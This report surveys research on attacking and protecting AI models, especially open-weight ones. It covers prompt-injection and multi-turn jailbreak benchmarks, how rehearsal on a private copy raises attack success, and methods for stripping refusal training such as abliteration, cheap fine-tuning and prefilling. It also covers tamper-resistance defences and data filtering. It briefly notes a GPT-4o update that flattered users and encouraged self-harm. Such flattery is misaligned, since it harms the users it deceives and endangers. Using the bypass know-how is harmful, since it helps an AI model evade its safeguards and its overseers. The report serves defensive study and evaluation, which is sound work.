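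Models have become harder to fool, partly because developers now train them against automated attackers. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, learned to write prompt injections by playing against defenders that were learning at the same time. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that the model found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, but they still describe robustness as "far from solved".

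The most recent large test supports them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of Google's Gemini 4 Argon share notes and a list of their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the copies had up to 320 attempts to make an agent call one tool unrelated to its task.

| Model under attack | Weights | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After 320 attempts |
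|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Private | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Private | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Private | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | Public | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Public | 1% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs around Gemini, and the tool calls were harmless, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. A model that makes such a call may still refuse to steal data. In a smaller test with AgentDojo's malicious goals and Google's outer defences switched on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash and broke only 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each. Gemini 3.6 Flash had resisted 1% of scenarios in the main test.

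The last three rows should still concern a firm choosing an open-weight model. An assistant built on one of these models needs a harness that stays safe even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Jailbreaks can also build up over several messages. The attacker might start with innocent questions and escalate, or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells network and AI security products. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also used an attacking model to hold a total of 499 conversations with the eight models, most lasting 5 to 10 turns.

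Single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded 64.21% of the time. The conversation figures ranged from 25.86% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2. Microsoft's Phi-4 tied for the lowest single-prompt rate, at 6.35%, but conversation attacks succeeded against it 54.20% of the time, so a buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have badly underestimated its vulnerability.

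The two tests used different requests, so the increase isn't purely due to longer conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, both wrote the conversational attacks and judged whether they had worked, and Cisco warns of false positives and false negatives. The testers also didn't examine the models' internals, although anyone can download the models and do so. A more capable attacker would probably succeed more often.

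### The arithmetic of rehearsal

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over 1,000 attempts and 99.3% over 5,000.

If the weights are private, the model's operator can slow these attempts or close the account, and the firm would notice a thousand strange invoices. With public weights, the attacker can make all 5,000 attempts on their own machine, paying only for computing time, and then send the firm the one that worked.

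An email that worked in rehearsal may still fail, because a model's replies are partly random and the firm's prompt may differ from the attacker's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time. If the same holds for the firm's model, the first email has about a 50% chance of succeeding, compared with 0.1% for an unrehearsed one.

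Practising on a model other than the target may be much less useful. Hofer and colleagues optimised strings of mostly meaningless text on a small Qwen model. The strings worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that people write in ordinary language can work more often on other models if they were first developed against a model that is hard to attack. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. If a firm runs an exact copy of a public model, attackers can practise on the same model they plan to attack.

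Attackers have gained less from the weights themselves than from being able to practice freely on a private copy. On the small Qwen model, Hofer and colleagues found that a search using only the model's replies succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a method that used gradients from the weights. Replacing words at random worked about as well as following the gradients. A private copy also shows the attacker the model's reasoning, which hosted services often hide. When Kurakin and colleagues let a weaker attacker see the reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios it resisted fell from 73% to 61%.

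Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can err in either direction. Attackers learn from their failures, and Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who saw the result of each try did better than one who made the same number of separate tries. But some goals may be almost impossible however often the attacker tries. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. It is useful as a rough guide to how much persistence can help an attacker, but it can't replace a test with thousands of real attempts.

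The formula also shows how large a test has to be. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a red team that makes 100 attempts will find nothing nine times out of ten. It would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The output check that let nothing through in 15,000 attacks could still have a failure rate of about 0.02%. At that rate, 5,000 more attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If a check is written in ordinary code, reviewers can at least read it to see whether it has a gap.

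### What hidden filters and rate limits add

A rate limit helps most when attackers can't rehearse on their own copy of the model. If the harness accepts 20 messages a day from a new sender, such an attacker needs 50 days, or a large supply of addresses, to make 1,000 attempts. The limit does almost nothing against someone who has already found a working attack, because they need only one message.

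An unpublished filter is more useful against an outside attacker, because they can't practise on it. Suppose it blocks nine of every ten attack emails, and a rehearsed attack fools the model half the time when it gets through. Each email then has a 5% chance of success. The attacker needs about 14 emails for an even chance of at least one success, and the filter will probably have stopped 12 or 13 of them. The blocked emails are useful if someone at the firm reviews them and blocks the sender or tightens the permissions.

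This assumes that the filter is unfamiliar to the attacker. If the firm uses a public filter and keeps only its settings secret, the attacker can practise on the same program with a range of settings. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90% of attacks when the attacker could see the filter's verdict and confidence score. If the settings leak, a firm that got a dozen warnings this month because they were secret may get none next month.

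The firm should therefore use hidden filters and rate limits as extra layers and judge the system without them.

### Competitions, bounties and disclosure

A small project that can't pay a large red team can invite strangers to attack its system. Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, which works out to less than $5 in prize money per success. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

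Open invitations work partly because nobody knows in advance who will have the best idea. The most widely effective attack template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one participant submitted every attack that used it. But the participants chose their own targets, so a competition doesn't test every part of a system equally.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of working attacks. Companies often combine it with expert testing. Anthropic tested the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) with help from red-teamers supported by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and from British and American government institutes.

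An open-source harness project with little money should probably pay for attacks that break a stated rule, such as one that sends mail to an address that isn't on the client list. The maintainers can fix such a fault and test the fix. Paying for every phrase that fools an open-weight model would soon use up the budget, and the maintainers couldn't repair the model.

This difference also complicates disclosure. With ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, and the details come out after the maintainer releases a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can train a better version but can't recall the old copies, so telling only the developer leaves everyone who runs the old version exposed. Those operators can narrow the permissions or add a filter only if they know about the flaw, so the finder should warn them too, with advice they can act on, before publishing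 the details.

It is less clear whether to publish the working attacks. Publishing them would help unskilled attackers for as long as people run the old copies. But skilled attackers can find their own, and secrecy also hurts defenders. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack tool with public code that they could compare with theirs, and it broke just 2 of 80 scenarios. A project tested with that tool alone would seem much safer than it was.

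As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues published the test environments without most of the attacks. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American institutes the full data. They also published 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. This selection protected users of closed models, but anyone still running that version of Qwen remains exposed to the published attacks.

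### What a credible report states

A claim that a system "passed red-teaming" means little unless readers know who attacked it and how hard they tried. A useful report on the accounting firm's assistant might contain entries like these (the figures are invented for illustration).

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The testers had the code, system prompt, client list and filter settings |
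| Access | They had their own copy of the weights and a test account on the firm's server |
| Budget | A named AI model made 5,000 attempts per goal, and two people spent 40 hours each |
| Failures | Mail to an unlisted address: 0 of 5,000. False figure in a summary: 212 of 5,000 |
| Cost of the defence | The assistant completed 81 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 88 without the defence |
| Retest | After the repair, the testers wrote new attacks and repeated the full budget |

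The report should also show that the attack was capable of working. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist planted instructions, reports an attempted adaptive test in which the attacking program never scored above zero against most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from in those runs. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims resistance only to static attacks.

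A simple check is to run the same attacks without the defence. When Narisetty and colleagues did this on their office tasks, no attack succeeded even against the unprotected agent, so the zero success rate they measured with Progent was not evidence that Progent works. They also recommend reporting how often the defence asks the user for approval.

Someone also has to check the scoring. When the model that Hofer and colleagues used to judge attacks on Qwen predicted a success, it was right only 52.3% of the time, so they took their final results from AgentDojo's checks instead. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

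A retest has to use new attacks, because a repair that blocks only the reported wording will pass a test that repeats that wording. The report also has to give the date and name the attacking model, because newer attackers can find failures that earlier ones miss. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in every scenario when three earlier Gemini models made 150 attempts each, but in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Argon itself.

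## Which safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A red team that only sends prompts tests a model as its developer released it, but anyone with the weights can change the model before using it. If a fraudster downloads the open-weight model behind the accounting firm's mail assistant and uses it to write fake invoices, the firm's permissions still protect its clients' files but have no effect on the fraudster's copy.

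### Safeguards outside the weights

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards, and a weight holder can get around each of them.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | What a weight holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | Run the model without them |
| Monitoring | The operator searches usage records for signs of misuse | Run the model on a private machine that the developer can't see |
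| Account bans | The operator shuts out users who break the rules | Use the model without an account |
| Recall | The operator withdraws or replaces a faulty model | Keep the old copy and share it |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Edit or retrain the weights until the model complies |

Only refusal training is in the weights, so it is the only one of the five that takes the fraudster any work to remove.

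A developer can recall a hosted model but not one whose weights people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that show this difference. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it published later that year and that people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

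Publishing filters alongside a model is still worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse. The accounting firm, for example, has no reason to switch off its filter. The institute adds that a developer who finds a serious fault can slow the model's spread by halting downloads, and can draw users away from the old version by releasing a safer one.

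### Why refusal is cheap to remove

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict a very large collection of text. Later training shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses, but mostly leaves that knowledge in place. For example, a model that refuses to write a phishing email has usually learned from many examples of phishing emails.

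Refusal can also be a simple feature of a model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, describes how Arditi and colleagues took 13 chat models and compared each model's average activity on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that space. Adding this direction to a model's activity made the model refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal while leaving most other behaviour intact. Abliteration is a permanent edit to the model that removes this direction. It needs a few hundred example prompts and one graphics processor, but no retraining.

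Retraining is cheap too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than $0.20. The model's weights are private, so the researchers retrained it through OpenAI's paid service. The paper argues that restricting the release of weights therefore does not fix the underlying weakness. That is a fair objection to companies that let customers retrain their models. But these companies can screen the training examples and close accounts, although a careful attacker can sometimes disguise the examples well enough to pass. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model without either check.

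Removing refusal doesn't make a model more knowledgeable. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit of this type raised a model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. This doesn't hinder a fraudster, because the model could already write invoices, but someone who wants help with a weapon gets only as much as the model knows or can look up.

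Newer models may resist the removal of refusal better than older ones, but nobody can assume so without testing them. The creator of a newer removal technique reports that the original one increasingly fails on recent models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models on 972 harmful prompts. After edits based on refusal directions, the newer model in each pair still refused between 1 percentage point fewer and 37 points more of the prompts than the older one. With the newer technique, the difference ranged from 26 points fewer to 34 points more. Only one of these increases, in a model family called OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. All the edits had a small search budget, so a persistent attacker might have removed more.

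The fraudster may not need to alter a model, because other people publish altered ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs, an AI security company, counted 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until a tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

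Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so the site could slow the spread by acting against them, but it could not stop it because copies are also on other sites and users' own machines. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs built on altered models and used a language model to classify them. A quarter were classed as explicitly malicious, and the rest as usable for either legitimate or harmful purposes. The totals count entries on the site, which may include several copies of the same weights.

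An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or less than 2%. Hugging Face had flagged about one in six of the altered models. The two studies counted in different ways, so their totals don't show a trend.

### Raising the cost of tampering

Some developers try to make a model's refusals, or its ignorance of a dangerous subject, hard to remove, but they can't make removal impossible. Anyone with the weights can keep training the model for as long as they like, and Casper and colleagues note that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to raise what Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor until tampering takes more data, computing power or skill than the attacker has.

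Researchers proposed many such methods in 2024. Circuit breakers, for instance, disrupt the internal activity that leads to a harmful answer. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) rehearses the attack during training. At each round the developer simulates several steps of harmful retraining, measures how the altered model behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the altered model will refuse more often. If θ stands for the weights and a(θ) for the weights after attack a, the training tries to minimise

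average over attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λU(θ).

H measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, U measures the damage to its ordinary abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. The weakness is that the average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate.

These early methods did not withstand much retraining. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often reported that their methods withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests the best lasted only a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine earlier defences, including TAR, by retraining a Llama model. The defences had lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to between 20% and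 34%, close to guessing. At one common training speed, retraining brought the score back above 60% in an average of 23 to 70 steps.

Even if a defence withstands thousands of retraining steps, Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they say nobody knows how big.

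### TamperBench

Earlier defences were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two involved retraining on harmless data, as a business might do to adapt a model, and six involved retraining on harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing the weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama with added defences.

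Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings of each attack on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They then took the highest score among the altered models that kept at least 90% of their original result on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack can seem successful even if it badly damages the model's general abilities. One Qwen model became very compliant after unrestricted retraining, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

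Every model's worst score was above 0.74. A few scored high before any tampering, including a Mistral model at 0.64, but tampering brought the worst scores of all undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights to between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered its Llama model's worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

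Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. In the best result, Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, and the harmfulness of one attacked Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength retraining still defeated Booster. Retraining on harmless data also made models more compliant with harmful requests, so the accounting firm could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by adapting it to the firm's own letters. A defence that fails against the fraudster might still prevent that.

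Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, although brief tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The benchmark tested only defences that make a model refuse, not models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. A specific, convincing answer may still be wrong, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the model would be of real help to a criminal.

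### Attacks that need no retraining

Defences against retraining rest on the assumption that an attacker has to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and a 2025 method called SEAM without retraining the models. SEAM is designed to shape the model so that any adjustment that improves its harmful answers worsens its ordinary ones, leaving an attacker who persists with a useless model.

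On three sets of harmful requests, abliteration and prefilling raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets it continue. SEAM did worst, with abliteration alone succeeding in 73% to 96% of cases on the largest Llama model tested. TAR held up better but still failed several times as often as it had without an attack.

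Those figures somewhat favour the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it harmfully. But someone with a private copy could make 96 versions without much trouble. The attacks worked because both defences had left the dangerous knowledge in the model and only made it harder to reach by retraining.

Developers can also train a model to resist abliteration. Kuo and colleagues added such training to existing defences and reduced the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Young cites a stronger result, in which training against the removal of the refusal direction reduced its success on a Llama model from 53% to 10%. But someone with the weights can retrain the model instead, so a defence has to resist abliteration, retraining and any combination of the two.

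### A limit on slowing retraining

Rosati and colleagues designed SpecDef, a method to slow retraining on any data, and then proved a limit on what it and similar methods can do.

Retraining lowers the model's error on the attacker's examples in small steps. A large step overshoots if the error curves sharply in some direction of change in the weights, so the sharpest curvature, L, limits the step size to about 1/L in every direction. Suppose the curvature is 1 in the direction the attacker cares about, and the developer raises it to 1,000,000 in another direction. Each step can then cover only about a millionth of the remaining distance, so going halfway takes about 693,000 steps. Before the change, a single step could have covered the whole distance. More sophisticated training methods need fewer steps, but the number still grows with L.

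SpecDef raises the curvature by magnifying part of a layer and inserting another layer that cancels the magnification, so the model gives the same answers as before. Altering ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model, takes less than 15 seconds.

However, an attacker who understands SpecDef's alteration can restore fast retraining with only a linear increase in the model's size. Rosati and colleagues prove this for a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Ciphers give the defender a much larger advantage, since adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key. SpecDef fails Kerckhoffs's test because it slows people who don't know about it but loses most of its effect against those who do. Its designers think it could help prevent accidental misuse, but conclude that a defence against determined attackers has to do something other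 than slow training. One candidate is leaving dangerous information out of the model, although *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't guarantee slow recovery by itself.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, which they sort by stage of a model's life.

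| Stage | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which kinds of harm can filtering prevent? Does it work across languages and for larger models? Can harmless data still teach dangerous abilities? |
| Tamper-resistant training | Can any defence outlast serious tampering? Can developers teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects? Can a model resist using harmful material that it looks up? |
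| Testing under tampering | What should a standard test contain? Which alterations show the worst case? How can testers tell which attacks and defences matter? How can anyone test thousands of models? |
| Releasing in stages | If a developer keeps some layers on its own server, can attackers reconstruct them? Can such a divided model run fast enough? Could special hardware or encryption help? |
| Tracing models | Can a hidden mark in the weights survive alteration? Can researchers trace the ancestry of models at scale? Can a developer prove how it trained a model? |

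TamperBench, which Casper helped design, is a step towards a standard test. Few developers report work of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only that for gpt-oss reported tests under tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing altered copies. Companies may do more than they publish, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also judged that technical safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

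### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer who can't prevent tampering can still find out, before publishing the weights, what an altered copy could do. Testing only whether the released version refuses harmful requests reveals little about this, because an attacker will remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b for misuse before releasing the model.

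The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by training it to research questions on the web and find errors in laboratory procedures, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

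OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model to the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether publishing the model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

To answer the first question, OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. The cybersecurity training barely helped. The altered model scored below o3, and neither completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded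 that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

The answer to the second question was less clear. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. But OpenAI hadn't trained DeepSeek's model for misuse, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and OpenAI published the weights.

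METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR was satisfied with how OpenAI handled five of the six most urgent recommendations, including one to check the biology tests for errors. The sixth was to state clearly what result would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how OpenAI drew its conclusion from them. METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its report. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

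### What a worst-case test can miss

The test is narrower than its name suggests. It measures the worst that OpenAI's researchers could do in 2025, but people with better methods will still have access to the weights later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their set-up was also simple. The model had a web browser and a command line with some security-testing software, but it worked alone instead of dividing the job among several agents. An attacker might also train the model on dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the pretraining data.

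Later attackers will have other AI models to help them. OpenAI used o3 to plant errors in laboratory procedures and make practice problems for gpt-oss, and someone who has the weights could later use a stronger model to prepare better ones. Repeated attempts may also make up for a model's lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 tries at each. That many failures would expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching a private copy of open-source code for vulnerabilities. The attempts also become cheaper as the price of computing falls.

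The imagined attacker had a limited budget, and METR points out that the study did not cover better-funded organisations. A biology company might spend far more on retraining the model for legitimate research and then publish the improved model. A malicious user could start from that version without paying for the retraining.

Comparing each release with models already available can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If every new model scores three points higher than the best open-weight model before it, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the best score has risen 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also judge the absolute level of risk. They think even small open models may eventually reach High. A developer who finds this in a worst-case test can't rely on refusal training to make the weights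 safe to publish.

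## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model before release?

Retraining easily removes a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. A developer can instead try to publish a model that never acquired that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a question.

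Omitting dangerous knowledge is the only safeguard a developer can build into public weights that leaves nothing to switch off. But anyone who has the weights can still try to put the knowledge back by training the model on it or pasting it into the prompt. The protection depends on how hard that is, and on whether the developer can leave out dangerous knowledge without also losing useful knowledge.

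### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is pretraining data filtering, which means deleting documents about a subject before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology related to biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering.

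A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so the filter works in two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. An ordinary text search then looked for these terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training set without further checks.
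2. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and judged which ones to delete.

The second stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model got the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers skipped the second stage and deleted every document that the text search had flagged. For a third, they used the second stage only on the last 50 billion tokens.

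The models' ignorance was hard to measure because some multiple-choice questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test. The researchers also found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

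### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the list of terms. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breakers and similar methods. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but taught the filtered models none of the missing biology. The accounting firm could probably adapt a filtered model to its own letters without accidentally restoring the dangerous knowledge.

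The resistance looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of this attack costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable documents may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computation. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain.

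Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the data left out of training are easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as other language models learn from text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without.

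Filtering affected the larger models more. Without the filter, the largest model was much better than the smallest at predicting mutations in viral proteins. With the filter, its advantage was only 36% as large, while its advantage on other proteins was almost unchanged. Filtering made predictions much worse for retroviruses but hardly changed them for the family that includes influenza.

Retraining on the deleted sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the largest model. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a similar weakness in Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model. Its developers filtered the training data, but harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers, where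 common techniques can recover it.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models these questions with and without the abstracts. When the prompt included the right abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers blocked many of these answers, so filtering and circuit breakers work better together than separately. But no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the abstract.

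This is a serious weakness now that agents can search the web, as the altered gpt-oss did in OpenAI's worst-case test. It is less clear how much the weakness would help a criminal. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper with a search tool can also read it without the model. They also designed their test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so their test shows that a filtered model can use what it reads, but not that it could combine many papers into a working plan.

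O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with subtle errors in one version and glaring ones in another, and added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

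### Habits and fragments

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, some of their models became easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be abusive, or try to help with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge.

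A filter can also miss facts that appear in fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, replacing the forbidden ones with a blank marker and keeping the rest of each document. Their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as the forbidden subject.

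The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford could still train it to refuse medical questions, so a model doesn't seem to need detailed knowledge of a subject to learn to decline questions about it.

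The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, not the resources an attacker would need to retrain it. Token filtering withstood retraining about ten times as long as a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after the model has acquired it.

### Gradient routing

Any filter depends on labels, and labels are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in Deep Ignorance catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The model learns from the hazardous documents the filter misses and loses whatever it could have learned from the harmless ones the filter deletes.

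Gradient routing keeps the documents and controls which weights learn from them. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This list of effects is the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that depend on the data and let only some of the adjustments through. In its simplest form, the rule is

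θ ← θ − η · m(x) · g(x),

where θ is a weight, g(x) is its gradient on text x, and η sets the size of the step. The mask m(x) is 1 if that weight may learn from the text and 0 if it may not.

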